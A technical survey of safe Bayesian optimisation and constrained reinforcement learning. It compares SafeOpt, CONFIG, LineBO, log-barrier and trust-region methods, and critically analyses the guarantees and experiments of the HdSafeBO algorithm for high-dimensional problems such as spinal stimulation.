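The weak point is their measure of violation, which adds up g over the run and counts a violation only if the total is negative, so safe samples cancel unsafe ones. For example, one sample at g = −5 followed by five at g = +1 counts as no violation. Zhou and Ji also show that making the algorithm aim for a slightly stricter constraint can bring the measure down to zero without changing the rate at which regret grows. But individual patients can still be seriously harmed when the measure is zero.

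### Why optimism can cross a gap

*Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CONFIG, an algorithm with a bound on true cumulative violation, in which safe samples do not offset unsafe ones. CONFIG samples the setting with the highest optimistic estimate of f among those where the optimistic estimate of g is at least 0.

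This is the per-sample test with a negative multiplier, so α is Φ(−β). The paper's experiments use β = 3, which makes α about 0.001. CONFIG excludes a point only if the model gives it at least about a 99.9% probability of being unsafe.

In the stimulation example, SafeOpt could not reach the best current, 8 mA, because 5 mA was unsafe. CONFIG can reach it, because after the first reading at 3 mA, every current passes the optimistic test, including 8 mA. The test is applied to each setting separately, so the currents in between don't have to be safe.

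More generally, as long as g stays within its confidence bounds, SafeOpt's estimated safe set lies inside the true safe set and has to grow outwards from the seed. CONFIG's set always contains the whole true safe set, and shrinks towards it as readings rule out unsafe settings. It therefore includes the best safe setting, wherever that lies. But it also includes unsafe settings, so in the example CONFIG might try 5 mA first.

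The bound on cumulative violation follows in two steps. If x passes the optimistic test, μ(x) is at least −βσ(x). The true g(x) is at most βσ(x) below μ(x), so it is at least −2βσ(x). A large violation is therefore possible only where the model is very uncertain, and sampling there reduces the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues then use a known limit on the sum of the standard deviations at the sampled settings, which gives

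cumulative violation ≤ 4β √( (T + 2) γ_T ).

The same argument gives a regret bound of the same form, which is identical to the bound for optimisation without constraints. For common kernels that are smooth enough, the average regret and the average constraint violation both shrink to zero. At least one sample is then close to the best safe value and violates the constraint very little, if at all.

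The violation bound has little practical value for short runs. With 100 samples and a norm bound of B = 10, as in the SafeOpt example, the formula allows a cumulative violation of more than 600 even when β is at its minimum of 10. The total could not exceed 1,000 under any algorithm, because no function within the norm bound can fall below −10.

CONFIG can also detect when a problem has no solution. If the optimistic estimate of g is negative everywhere, with high probability no setting is safe. Xu and colleagues tested this on 50 problems without a safe setting, and the algorithm detected this every time, after about 16 samples on average. A method that starts from a safe seed can't be used on such problems. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* uses the same test for problems with several objectives, which it combines with random weights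 before each sample.

On 48 random problems, SafeOpt had almost no violations, but its regret grew almost linearly because it could get stuck at a local optimum. CONFIG did about as well as constrained expected improvement, the standard method, which multiplies expected improvement by the probability of safety. CONFIG's advantage was its proof of convergence, which constrained expected improvement lacked at the time. *Convergence Rates of Constrained Expected Improvement* (2025) has since proved convergence rates for the standard method with a single constraint.

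The strict method, SafeOpt, found a good setting sooner than CONFIG in two of six artificial test problems. Xu and colleagues explain that this happens when the best safe setting lies in the same safe region as the seed. SafeOpt then benefits from staying nearby, while CONFIG uses samples to explore the rest of the space. But when the algorithms tuned three parameters of a heating controller in a simulated building, CONFIG found its best compromise between energy use and comfort within 15 samples, and SafeOpt explored too cautiously to match it.

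### The price of a strictly safe policy

The sharpest result is in reinforcement learning. The usual model there is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among S states by choosing among A actions. Each action leads to the next state with unknown probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In a constrained process, the policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total of a second, safety-related reward at or above a limit b. Later steps usually count for less in both totals, by an amount set by a discount factor. A factor of 0.99, for example, gives an effective horizon H of 100 steps.

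Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two demands on the policy that the algorithm returns. In both cases its reward must be within ε of the best. Under relaxed feasibility, it may also miss the limit b by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it must meet b exactly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are:

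| Demand on the returned policy | Samples |
|---|---|
| No constraint | SAH³/ε² |
| Relaxed feasibility | SAH³/ε² |
| Strict feasibility | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the largest margin by which any policy exceeds b, and it can be anything up to H. Strict feasibility needs (H/ζ)² times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. With a horizon H of 100, that is 100 times as many if ζ is 10 and 10,000 times as many if ζ is 1. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can remove the difference in the worst case.

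The factor comes from a safety margin. To be sure of meeting b in spite of estimation errors, the algorithm has to aim for b plus a margin m. One way to gain the margin is to follow the safest policy in a fraction m/ζ of runs and the best policy in the others, which reduces the reward by at most H·m/ζ. To keep this reduction below ε, the algorithm can use a margin of at most about εζ/H. It therefore has to estimate the safety total to within εζ/H instead of ε. Halving an error takes four times as many samples, so reducing it by a factor of H/ζ takes (H/ζ)² times as many.

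For example, with H = 100, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, the margin can be at most 0.1. If only a few policies are safe, and they barely satisfy the constraint, the margin has to be tiny.

The algorithm uses ζ to set its margin, but the designer need not know ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of two from about SAH³/ζ² additional samples. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), which considers several constraints at once, notes that any underestimate of ζ also works but gives a weaker sample bound.

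The strict requirement applies only to the returned policy, not to the samples, which in this work come from a simulator where nobody can get hurt. The constraint is also on an expected total, so individual runs can end badly even under a strictly feasible policy.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, replace the simulator with complete episodes of H steps in the real environment. The number of episodes needed grows as SAH³/ε² in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict one, so the ratio between the two is the same as with a simulator. But the training episodes may still violate the constraint, because the algorithm deliberately underestimates costs to explore. The policy it returns is a random mixture of all the policies from training, and this mixture can meet the limit even if some of those policies do not, because the others stay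 far enough below it.

For processes that run indefinitely without discounting, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound for strict feasibility that also grows as 1/ζ².

Other algorithms keep training safe in the sense that each policy they try meets the constraint in expectation. One of them, DOPE, starts from a known safe policy, and Liu and colleagues give its regret over K episodes as √(S²AH⁶K) divided by that policy's safety margin. The best possible regret without constraints grows as √(SAH³K). With 10 states (S), 10 steps per episode (H) and a margin of 1, the first expression is 100 times the second. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a loose step in the proof, so this ratio is not a reliable measure of how much safe training increases regret.

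### Which results compare the two demands directly

Among these results, only those on strict and relaxed feasibility cover both requirements in the same problem and prove that the stricter one needs more samples. They measure how many samples it takes to find a safe answer, which is different from protecting a patient during the trials.

In safe sampling, SafeOpt and CONFIG differ most clearly when the best setting lies beyond an unsafe gap. SafeOpt will never reach that setting from its seed, however many samples it takes, while CONFIG will eventually do about as well as the best setting. Without a gap, dividing one method's bound by the other's doesn't show how many more samples it takes to never fail, because both are upper bounds and they measure different things. SafeOpt's bound is on the number of samples needed to get close to the best reachable setting, while CONFIG's is on the total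 shortfall, summed over samples, from the best safe setting anywhere.

The bandit results are suggestive at most. No lower bound shows that the T^(2/3) rate for safe linear bandits is necessary. The lower bound for drug trials applies to a learner that may use every safe dose from the start, and the lower bound for active learning applies to a learner that may sample unsafe arms freely.

The looser requirements in these theorems limit a total, an average or the final answer. None of them sets a threshold on the probability that a particular sample is safe, so the theorems don't show how many samples a designer would save by lowering that threshold, α, from 0.9995 to 0.95.

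## Why many parameters make strict safety expensive

The number of samples a designer saves by lowering α from 0.9995 to 0.95 depends on the number of parameters, d, and on how the algorithm searches. As d grows, SafeOpt has more candidate settings to list, its multiplier has to cover all of them, there is more to learn about g, and one reading shows a smaller share of the settings to be safe. The first two difficulties are specific to SafeOpt and its relatives, while the other two affect any method that relies on a Gaussian process. Below, every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1.

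### The grid

With ten values per parameter, SafeOpt has 10 candidates for one parameter, 1,000 for three, a million for six and 10⁴⁰ for forty. To find the expanders, it also compares safe candidates with those outside the safe set, which for a million candidates means up to 250 billion pairs in every round. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) consider SafeOpt difficult to use with more than three parameters for this reason. A coarser grid doesn't help much, because even two values per parameter make about a trillion candidates for forty parameters, and each step then crosses a parameter's whole range.

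The grid uses computing time, not trials, and an algorithm can avoid it by testing one setting at a time. A particle-swarm version of SafeOpt replaces the fixed grid with a moving set of candidates. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) search a continuous space for the safe setting where a reading would be most informative about the constraint. They prove that the search is safe with high probability and learns the constraint to any desired precision. Their later method, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, adds an ordinary acquisition function and also learns the value of the safe optimum. Both methods remove the grid, but learning g precisely throughout a 40-dimensional region still takes a great many samples.

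### One bound for every candidate

With 10^d candidates, the multiplier that Srinivas and colleagues use for a finite list grows with d, while the two smaller multipliers from earlier stay the same. The values at the hundredth sample, for δ = 0.05, are:

| Parameters | β covering every candidate | β covering the 100 samples taken | β for one sample, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.29 | 1.64 |
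| 10 | 8.5 | 3.29 | 1.64 |
| 40 | 14.5 | 3.29 | 1.64 |

A continuous space has the same problem. *Enhancing Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization via Newton Methods* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound in which β² is 2 ln(M/δ), where M is the number of small balls needed to cover the space. M grows exponentially with the dimension d, so β grows roughly as √d.

After a noise-free reading of 1, a setting passes the safety test within 0.18 length scales of the measured one when there is one parameter, but only within 0.07 when there are forty, because the multiplier is larger. Strict safety does not require this larger multiplier, which covers 10⁴⁰ settings when the algorithm will try only a hundred. If the Gaussian process is correct, the multiplier of 3.29 in the table is enough to guarantee safety for the whole run.

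### More to learn

A frequentist guarantee cannot use the smaller multiplier, because it has to hold for every g within the norm bound. Its multiplier depends on the information gain, which also grows with d. Srinivas and colleagues proved these upper bounds on the growth of the maximum information gain γ_T, leaving out constants:

| Kernel | Growth of γ_T |
|---|---|
| Linear | d · ln T |
| Squared exponential | (ln T)^(d+1) |
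| Matérn with smoothness ν | T^( d(d+1) / (2ν + d(d+1)) ) · ln T |

The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions than the squared exponential. With the common choice ν = 5/2, the exponent of T is 0.29 for one parameter, 0.96 for ten and 0.997 for forty. An exponent close to 1 means that each new sample could be almost as informative as the first, because earlier samples give so little information about the rest of the space.

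SafeOpt's sample bound is finite only if γ grows more slowly than √T, because the bound depends on the product of β² and γ, and β² grows with γ. With ν = 5/2 and the rates above, this holds only for a single parameter, though sharper rates would allow somewhat more. The squared exponential kernel meets the condition for any d, but with ten parameters (ln T)²² falls below T only once T reaches about 10⁴⁴.

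The effect on the multiplier is milder in a short run. With the norm bound of 10, noise level of 0.1 and δ of 0.05 from the SafeOpt example, a hundred readings at one setting have an information gain of 4.6, which makes the multiplier 13.9. If all hundred are at unrelated settings, the gain is 231 and the multiplier is 31.6.

With many parameters, settings are unrelated unless an algorithm deliberately places them close together. The average squared distance between two random settings with d parameters is d/6. With a squared exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is 0.72 for one parameter, 0.04 for ten and 0.0003 for twenty-four. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) estimated the information gain for samples spread evenly over the space. With 18 parameters, the model became visibly different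 from one in which all settings are unrelated only after about 3,000 samples. With 24 parameters, 5,000 samples were not enough. Such a model is also of little use for finding good settings, so the difficulty is not specific to safety.

### The volume within reach

After a noise-free reading of 1, the looser rule (α = 0.95) reaches 0.56ℓ and the strict one (α = 0.9995) reaches 0.30ℓ, where ℓ is the length scale, so the looser rule goes 1.9 times as far along a line. In d dimensions, the settings within reach fill a ball, whose volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius. The ratio of the two volumes is

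(0.561 / 0.297)^d = 1.887^d,

which is 3.6 for two parameters, about 570 for ten and about 10¹¹ for forty.

With many parameters, neither the strict rule nor the looser one can cover the whole space. With ℓ = 0.5 and ten parameters, a ball of radius 0.56ℓ fills about eight millionths of the space, and full coverage would take at least 130,000 readings with the looser rule and 75 million with the strict one. With forty parameters, these minimums rise to 3 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10⁴¹. The strict minimum is then about 10¹¹ times the looser one, but neither search is feasible.

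The strict rule slows a search far less when the search follows only one direction. Suppose a better setting lies three length scales from the seed, and g is 1 everywhere between them. If each step goes as far as the latest reading allows, the looser rule needs 6 steps and the strict rule needs 11. Combining the readings would bring the two numbers closer.

The algorithm still has to find the right direction. Estimating the slope of f in every direction takes roughly one reading per parameter, and these can stay close to a setting already known to be safe. Noise makes this harder for the strict rule, because halving the distance between readings quadruples the number needed for an equally accurate slope. If both rules use their full reach, the strict one needs up to 3.6 times as many readings to find a direction, and this factor doesn't grow with d.

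The calculation treats each reading separately and assumes a large safety margin at every step. It is an estimate of scale, not a lower bound for any algorithm. It suggests that methods that search locally should be able to maintain strict safety without too many samples, and several such methods exist.

### Searching one line at a time

LineBO, an algorithm by Kirschner and colleagues, chooses a direction, optimises along the line in that direction through the best setting found so far, and then repeats from the new best setting. SafeOpt is easy to run on a line because the safe set there is an interval and only its two ends can be expanders. The safe version of LineBO therefore runs SafeOpt on each line, with a single Gaussian process that uses the readings from every line.

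With d parameters, a random direction captures on average only 1/d of the squared slope of f, so the algorithm needs more lines as d grows. Near an optimum where f is bowl-shaped, the proven error bound after T samples shrinks as d^1.5/√T for the squared exponential kernel, up to logarithms. Keeping that bound constant therefore takes samples in proportion to d³, or 64 times as many for forty parameters as for ten. Elsewhere the guarantee is much weaker, and halving the global error bound takes 2^((d−1)/2) times as many lines, a factor of about 23 for ten parameters and 740,000 for forty. If f depends on only a few directions, d can be replaced by their number.

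These rates apply only without safety constraints. With constraints, Kirschner and colleagues prove that each line search is safe, but not that the sequence of lines will reach the best safe setting. The method can fail even with two parameters if the safe region is U-shaped. To get from one arm of the U to the other, the search has to go around the bend, where settings may be worse than the best one found so far. Since LineBO always draws its next line through that best setting, it may never start from the bend. SafeOpt would eventually get past the bend.

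The main test was on the Swiss Free Electron Laser (SwissFEL), a machine that produces short X-ray pulses. Operators must regularly retune it to increase the pulse energy. Experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters to tune. The safe version kept the pulse energy above a required minimum, and after 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, it had found a better setting than the experts' previous one. It also converged faster than the version without the constraint, because the constraint ruled out some poor settings. Kirschner and colleagues report a single successful run with 40 parameters.

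The electron-beam experiment was a fairly gentle test of safety. The machine also has to limit electron losses from the beam, but the monitors that measure them were unavailable. The only constraint applied was a minimum for the quantity the algorithm was trying to increase, so improving the objective also moved the search away from the limit. In the spinal stimulation example, by contrast, more current may both strengthen the grip and bring the patient closer to harm. The number of samples would also be a problem there, since 600 trials at eight a day take 75 days.

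Kirschner and colleagues also ran simulations with constraints, repeating each one 100 times from random starting points. As in the laser test, the constraint was a limit on the objective itself. LineBO found better settings than SafeOpt on a function of two parameters, and better settings than the particle-swarm version of SafeOpt on functions of six and ten. Because the particle-swarm version is a heuristic, it lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of exploring the reachable safe set.

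### Staying inside certified balls

Fiedler and colleagues adapt their LoSBO algorithm to problems with more parameters in LoS-GP-UCB. In both algorithms, a reading y at one setting guarantees that every setting within a distance of (y − E)/L is safe, where E is the largest possible noise and L is the Lipschitz constant. The safe set therefore consists of overlapping balls around earlier samples. LoS-GP-UCB runs an ordinary gradient search for the highest GP-UCB score inside each ball, so it needs neither a grid nor SafeOpt's expanders.

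Every sample is certain to be safe if E and L are correct. Fiedler and colleagues tested the method on functions of two, six and ten parameters, with 100 samples per run and 100 runs per function. On these functions, they compared it only with random search. On functions of one parameter, the method did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than SafeOpt with a rigorous multiplier. As with LoSBO, there is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting, and without expanders, nothing specifically directs it to enlarge its safe set.

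Guaranteeing safety with a Lipschitz constant L also becomes more restrictive as the number of parameters d grows. Under a Gaussian process with unit variance, the slope of g in a given direction has a standard deviation of 1/ℓ, but the slope in the steepest direction is typically about √d/ℓ. L has to allow for the steepest direction, so a reading of 1 guarantees safety only within about 0.32ℓ with ten parameters and 0.16ℓ with forty. The probability test applies only to the setting the algorithm would try next, so even with α = 0.9995 its reach stays at 0.30ℓ for any d.

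In the tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L by evaluating each function on a fine grid, which is easy for a simulated function but impossible on a real machine with ten parameters.

### Log barriers

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, don't use a Gaussian process at all. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, tries to maximise

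f(x) + η · ln g(x),

where η is a small positive number. The second term is called a log barrier, because it falls towards minus infinity as g approaches zero and so pushes the search away from the safety limit. A smaller η lets the search get closer to the limit.

At each step, the algorithm takes readings at random settings on a small sphere around the current one and uses them to estimate the slopes of f and g. It then moves uphill on the combined function, using a known limit on how quickly the slopes can change to work out how far it can go without reaching g = 0. Sampling on a small sphere keeps the test settings close to the current one, whereas the more usual normal distribution could occasionally place one far outside the safe region. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the whole run stays safe.

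The number of samples LB-SGD needs grows only as d², where d is the number of parameters, so going from ten parameters to forty multiplies it by 16. For SafeOpt, the corresponding term may grow exponentially with d. But LB-SGD's sample requirement rises steeply as the target error ε shrinks. It is on the order of d²/ε⁷, or d²/ε⁶ if the problem is convex and so has no separate local optima. Halving the error in the general case therefore takes 128 times as many samples.

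Most of those measurements are needed near the safety limit. The slope of the barrier is η times the slope of g, divided by g, so when g is small, a slight error in measuring it causes a large error in the slope. The search may come as close to the limit as g ≈ η, where g must be known to within about η². This takes on the order of 1/η⁴ measurements at every step, and the algorithm needs about 1/η³ steps.

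Usmanova and colleagues attribute part of this sample requirement to safety. For convex problems whose constraints are known in advance, an earlier method needs only about d²/ε³ samples. The extra factor of 1/ε³ in their own bound is 1,000 when ε is 0.1. But this compares the guarantees of two algorithms, and Usmanova and colleagues know of no lower bound for safe optimisation with unknown constraints, even in the convex case. A better algorithm may therefore need fewer extra samples.

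LB-SGD gives up the search for a global optimum. Unless the problem is convex, it guarantees only a stationary point, a setting from which no small safe move gives a clear improvement. According to Usmanova and colleagues, it can solve high-dimensional problems on which LineBO struggles.

These methods show that strict safety can be feasible with many parameters. A designer who starts from a tolerable setting can search for a better one while keeping nearly every run safe, without exploring the whole space. However, guaranteeing that the search finds the best reachable setting takes too many samples to be practical.

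### Trust regions

Local search is also popular where safety doesn't matter. The best-known method, TuRBO, confines each search to a trust region, a box around the best setting found so far. As Tang and Paulson (2026) describe in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, the box grows after several improvements in a row and shrinks after several failures. TuRBO can run several trust regions at once, each with its own Gaussian process. To choose a sample, it draws random functions from these models and takes the setting where one of them has its best value.

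A box that spans a fifth of every parameter's range contains only about 10⁻²⁸ of the volume of a 40-dimensional space, so TuRBO is not designed to cover the space. However, readings within the box are informative about one another because two random settings there are typically 0.52 apart, or about one length scale if ℓ is 0.5, compared with five length scales in the full space. The box may still contain unsafe settings, so staying inside it does not ensure safety.

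The box also has to be small for this to work. Tang and Paulson found that with a length scale of ℓ = 0.5 and at least 40 parameters, readings in a box of side 0.4 were still almost unrelated. Readings in boxes of side 0.1 or 0.2 were related, but a length scale much longer than the box can make the model too smooth to represent local detail.

### Length scales that grow with √d

Hvarfner and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy that keeps the whole space. They put a prior distribution on each length scale and multiply its typical value by √d, so that length scales grow at the same rate as typical distances. Individual length scales can still be adjusted up or down to fit the data. At the prior's most probable value, about 0.2√d, two random settings are about two length scales apart for any number of parameters.

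With this one change and a fixed signal variance, ordinary Bayesian optimisation matched or beat specialised methods on most of the realistic test problems, which had between 12 and 6,392 parameters. The largest problem was teaching a simulated humanoid robot to walk. The result suggests that a poor choice of prior caused many earlier failures. Under the usual priors, which favour short length scales, f is too complicated to learn from the available samples.

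Part of the explanation is how the model is fitted. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, show that if fitting starts from short length scales, the gradients that should correct them can vanish. The √d prior adds its own gradient towards longer length scales. When they fitted a model to a single reading, the length scale moved to the most probable value under the prior.

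Researchers disagree about whether trust regions are still useful with these longer length scales. Chen and colleagues combine the two by fitting one Gaussian process with √d scaling to all the data and using its slopes and curvatures to build a quadratic model in each trust region. Their method outperformed TuRBO in tests with up to 300 parameters, partly because TuRBO's separate models don't share data.

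Tang and Paulson argue that the length scale should also grow with the side L of the trust region, as L√d. Their version of TuRBO beat both the original TuRBO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation with √d scaling on three artificial functions of 50 and 100 parameters, and on a 60-parameter rover path-planning problem. TuRBO with √d scaling alone did no better than the original.

Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable conclusion about trust regions in *BO-Arena*. They found that adding trust regions to ordinary Bayesian optimisation with √d scaling brought no improvement on any of the problems in their comparison. Their benchmark has six problems with 60 to 6,392 parameters, and they ran each method 20 times per problem, mostly for 1,000 samples.

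The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since Doumont and colleagues used the √d prior, not the L√d one. But there are reasons to give the result from Doumont and colleagues more weight. They found that the ranking of methods on artificial functions of 100 parameters changed completely from one function to the next, and most of Tang and Paulson's evidence comes from such functions. Tang and Paulson also refitted most of their models only after every tenth sample. Doumont and colleagues suspect that infrequent refitting weakened the ordinary method in an earlier paper from Tang and Paulson's group. None of these comparisons includes a safety constraint.

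### What longer length scales change

The ratio between the two volumes stays at 1.887^d when ℓ changes, because both radii are multiples of ℓ, but the distance a search has to cover in units of ℓ changes. The table gives the number of full-reach steps to a setting at a typical distance, if g is 1 throughout, and the minimum number of readings to cover the whole space. The shorter length scale is fixed at 0.5, and the longer one is the most probable value under Hvarfner and colleagues' prior.

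| Parameters | Length scale | Steps, α = 0.95 | Steps, α = 0.9995 | Readings to cover, α = 0.95 | Readings to cover, α = 0.9995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 9 | 130,000 | 75 million |
| 10 | 0.65 | 4 | 7 | 10,000 | 6 million |
| 40 | 0.50 | 10 | 18 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10⁴¹ |
| 40 | 1.30 | 4 | 7 | 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ |

With √d scaling, the number of steps no longer depends on the number of parameters, and the strict rule still needs less than twice as many steps as the looser one. Covering the space ball by ball remains impossible with forty parameters. A smooth model can do better than these figures by combining many readings. Hvarfner and colleagues found that, with their scaling, the information gain from 1,000 readings barely increases beyond about 100 parameters. So if g is this smooth, the case for relaxing the constraint is weaker than the volume ratio suggests.

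Assuming a long length scale is much riskier for g than for f, because a wrong assumption about f wastes samples, while a wrong assumption about g leads the algorithm to approve unsafe settings. The √d rule assumes that each parameter matters less when there are more of them. With 40 parameters and ℓ = 1.30, a single reading of 1 would let the algorithm with α = 0.95 move any one parameter through 73% of its range, compared with 28% at ℓ = 0.5. If that parameter is the current on an electrode next to a sensitive nerve, the patient could be hurt on the second trial.

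With only a few readings, the fitted length scale comes almost entirely from the prior, so the data cannot correct the mistake in time. A strict threshold reduces the permitted move from 73% to 38% but relies on the same length scale. When Fiedler and colleagues ran a rigorous version of SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long, 12.57% of runs included a safety violation, although the guarantee was meant to allow at most 1%.

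## Relaxing the constraint with thousands of parameters: the HdSafeBO algorithm

Wei and colleagues designed HdSafeBO to save samples by "slightly relaxing" the hard constraint, so that each sample only has to be safe with a probability of at least α. They argue that existing safe methods are too cautious to make progress when a setting has hundreds or thousands of parameters. In experiments with up to 3,575 parameters, HdSafeBO found better settings than every method they compared it with, and fewer of its samples were unsafe.

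HdSafeBO has three main parts: the relaxed constraint, an embedding that describes each setting with fewer numbers, and a trust region that keeps the search near the best safe setting found so far. The embedding and trust region could also save samples under a strict constraint, so good results alone don't show that relaxing the constraint helped. *High-dimensional Optimistic Safe Optimization with Projection to Distance-preserving, Quasi-physical Spaces* (Yi, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had already combined an optimistic approach to safety with a distance-preserving embedding.

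### One round of HdSafeBO

The algorithm starts from a set of initial readings and repeats six steps:

1. Encode every setting sampled so far as a point z in a smaller space, the latent space, and fit one Gaussian process for f and one for g there.
2. Draw a box, the trust region, around the best safe sample so far.
3. Keep the points in the box that pass the optimistic safety test μ(z) + βσ(z) ≥ 0, where μ and σ come from the model of g.
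4. Choose among them by Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the model of f and takes the point where that function is highest.
5. Decode the point into a full setting x and sample the real system there.
6. Update the best safe sample and the size of the box.

Thompson sampling makes it easy to choose several settings at once, because each random function can peak at a different setting. In most of the simulations, HdSafeBO chose ten settings per round.

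A sample counts as a success only if its safety reading is positive and its score beats the best safe score so far. Otherwise it counts as a failure. As in TuRBO, the box doubles in width after a run of successes and halves after a run of failures. When the box reaches its minimum width, HdSafeBO resets it to the initial width and keeps all the readings.

In the stimulation example, after one reading of 1.5 at 3 mA, every current passes the optimistic test with β = 2. If the box extends 1 mA to each side, the next current must lie between 2 and 4 mA, where the model gives at least an 87% probability of safety. All the protection at this stage comes from the box, because the test starts to exclude settings only after bad readings.

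A box of a given width protects less when there are many parameters. In 50 dimensions, a random point in the box is typically about four half-widths from the centre.

### What the safety test guarantees

Proposition 4.1 in the paper assumes that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process. If β satisfies Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α, then at every step and for every setting x,

P( g(x) ≥ μ(x) + βσ(x) ) ≥ α.

If x passes the test, its upper estimate μ(x) + βσ(x) is at least 0, so g(x) is at least 0 with probability at least α.

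This is the quantile rule with the sign of β reversed, because HdSafeBO adds βσ where the earlier rule subtracts it. For α = 0.95, β can therefore be at most −1.64, which makes the test pessimistic again.

Wei and colleagues note that the usual choice of β, which keeps g below its upper estimate with high probability, would violate the probabilistic requirement. Yet they set β = 2 in all their main experiments. Since Φ(2) is 0.977, the proposition guarantees only α = 0.023. A setting passes even if it has a 97% probability of being unsafe under the model, so "slightly" understates how far the constraint has been relaxed.

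The second guarantee limits the cumulative violation V_T after T samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E[V_T] ≤ (1 − α) √( C₁ T β_T γ_T ),

where C₁ is the constant C from SafeOpt's sample bound and γ_T is the maximum information gain. β_T is not the β in the safety test but the square of the GP-UCB multiplier for a finite list of candidates.

The argument is close to the one for CONFIG, the optimistic algorithm that searches the whole space, but it adds that a setting which passes the test can be unsafe only if g falls below its upper estimate. This happens with probability at most 1 − α, which gives the first factor in the bound.

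With α = 0.023, the factor 1 − α lowers the bound by only 2%. The bound is also very loose. If the readings are unrelated to one another, C₁γ_T equals 4T at any noise level, and the square root becomes 2T√β_T. For 300 samples and δ = 0.05, this exceeds 3,000 even with a single candidate. In the paper's synthetic test, the actual total over 300 samples was 27.

Wei and colleagues argue that the trust region tightens the bound, because there is less to learn about g in a small region. But the trust region moves and sometimes returns to its initial width, so the samples from a whole run can still come from a large part of the space. Neither guarantee limits the number of samples needed to find a good setting, so the claim that HdSafeBO saves samples is based on experiments.

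### Carrying the guarantee through the embedding

HdSafeBO applies its safety test in the latent space, but the patient or robot receives the decoded setting. The guarantee carries over if the kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two settings, and if the decoder Π⁻¹ preserves distances:

d(z, z′) = d( Π⁻¹(z), Π⁻¹(z′) ) for all latent points z and z′.

An embedding with this property is called isometric. The covariances are then the same in both spaces, so the model gives the same μ and σ for a latent point as for its decoded setting. One step in the published proof is invalid because it treats the upper estimate of g, which is fixed given the data, as random. The conclusion still holds for any setting that passes the test, since Proposition 4.1 applies to it directly.

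Suppose settings have three parameters but all lie on a tilted flat sheet. Two coordinates on the sheet describe each setting exactly and preserve the distances between settings. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such a sheet by identifying the directions in which the data varies most.

The model can be wrong about settings that don't lie on the sheet, because two settings, one directly above the other, get the same coordinates. It then treats a safe reading at one as a reading at the other. This is harmless if g doesn't depend on the missing direction, so Wei and colleagues recommend PCA when the number of components exceeds the number of dimensions that affect the functions. On a real machine, a designer would usually have to guess how many dimensions do.

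For data that don't lie on a flat sheet, Wei and colleagues use an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress each setting and reconstruct it. Extra training terms encourage it to preserve distances. In the stimulation problem, distances in the latent space had a 0.97 correlation with the original distances, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary autoencoder, but the proposition requires them to be exactly equal. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect embedding could lead to unsafe samples and advise designers to check the distances before a trial begins.

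### A test with 1,000 parameters

The synthetic test satisfied all the assumptions. Wei and colleagues drew f and g from Gaussian processes with a length scale of 0.05. Each setting had 1,000 parameters, but only 40 underlying dimensions affected the functions, and PCA reduced each setting to 50 numbers. Each run used 500 samples, including 200 initial ones, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

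HdSafeBO's best safe score was 3.96, while LineBO, the best of the other methods, reached 3.07. HdSafeBO's safe fraction was 0.81, against 0.77 to 0.78 for the others. Its cumulative violation was 27.4, against 36.6 to 39.6. SafeOpt could not expand its safe set from the initial points.

Most of these baselines appear to be no safer than choosing settings at random. The safety limit was −0.75 on the scale of the drawn function. If that function has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a random setting is safe with probability Φ(0.75) = 0.77. Its average violation is 0.131, which adds up to 39.4 over 300 samples. Most of the baselines match both the 0.77 and the 39.4 almost exactly, which supports the assumption of unit variance and indicates that the violation totals leave out the 200 initial samples.

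Even the baselines' scores match what we would expect from chance. About 387 of 500 random settings would be safe, and the highest of 387 standard normal values averages about 2.95.

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with every method working in the same 50-dimensional embedding. The table adds the calculated values for random sampling.

| Method | Best safe score | Safe fraction | Cumulative violation |
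|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings (calculated) | 2.95 | 0.77 | 39.4 |
| Constrained expected improvement | 2.92 | 0.77 | 39.2 |
| CONFIG | 2.99 | 0.77 | 39.1 |
| LineBO | 3.03 | 0.79 | 36.3 |
| SCBO | 3.15 | 0.77 | 38.5 |
| HdSafeBO | 3.96 | 0.81 | 27.4 |

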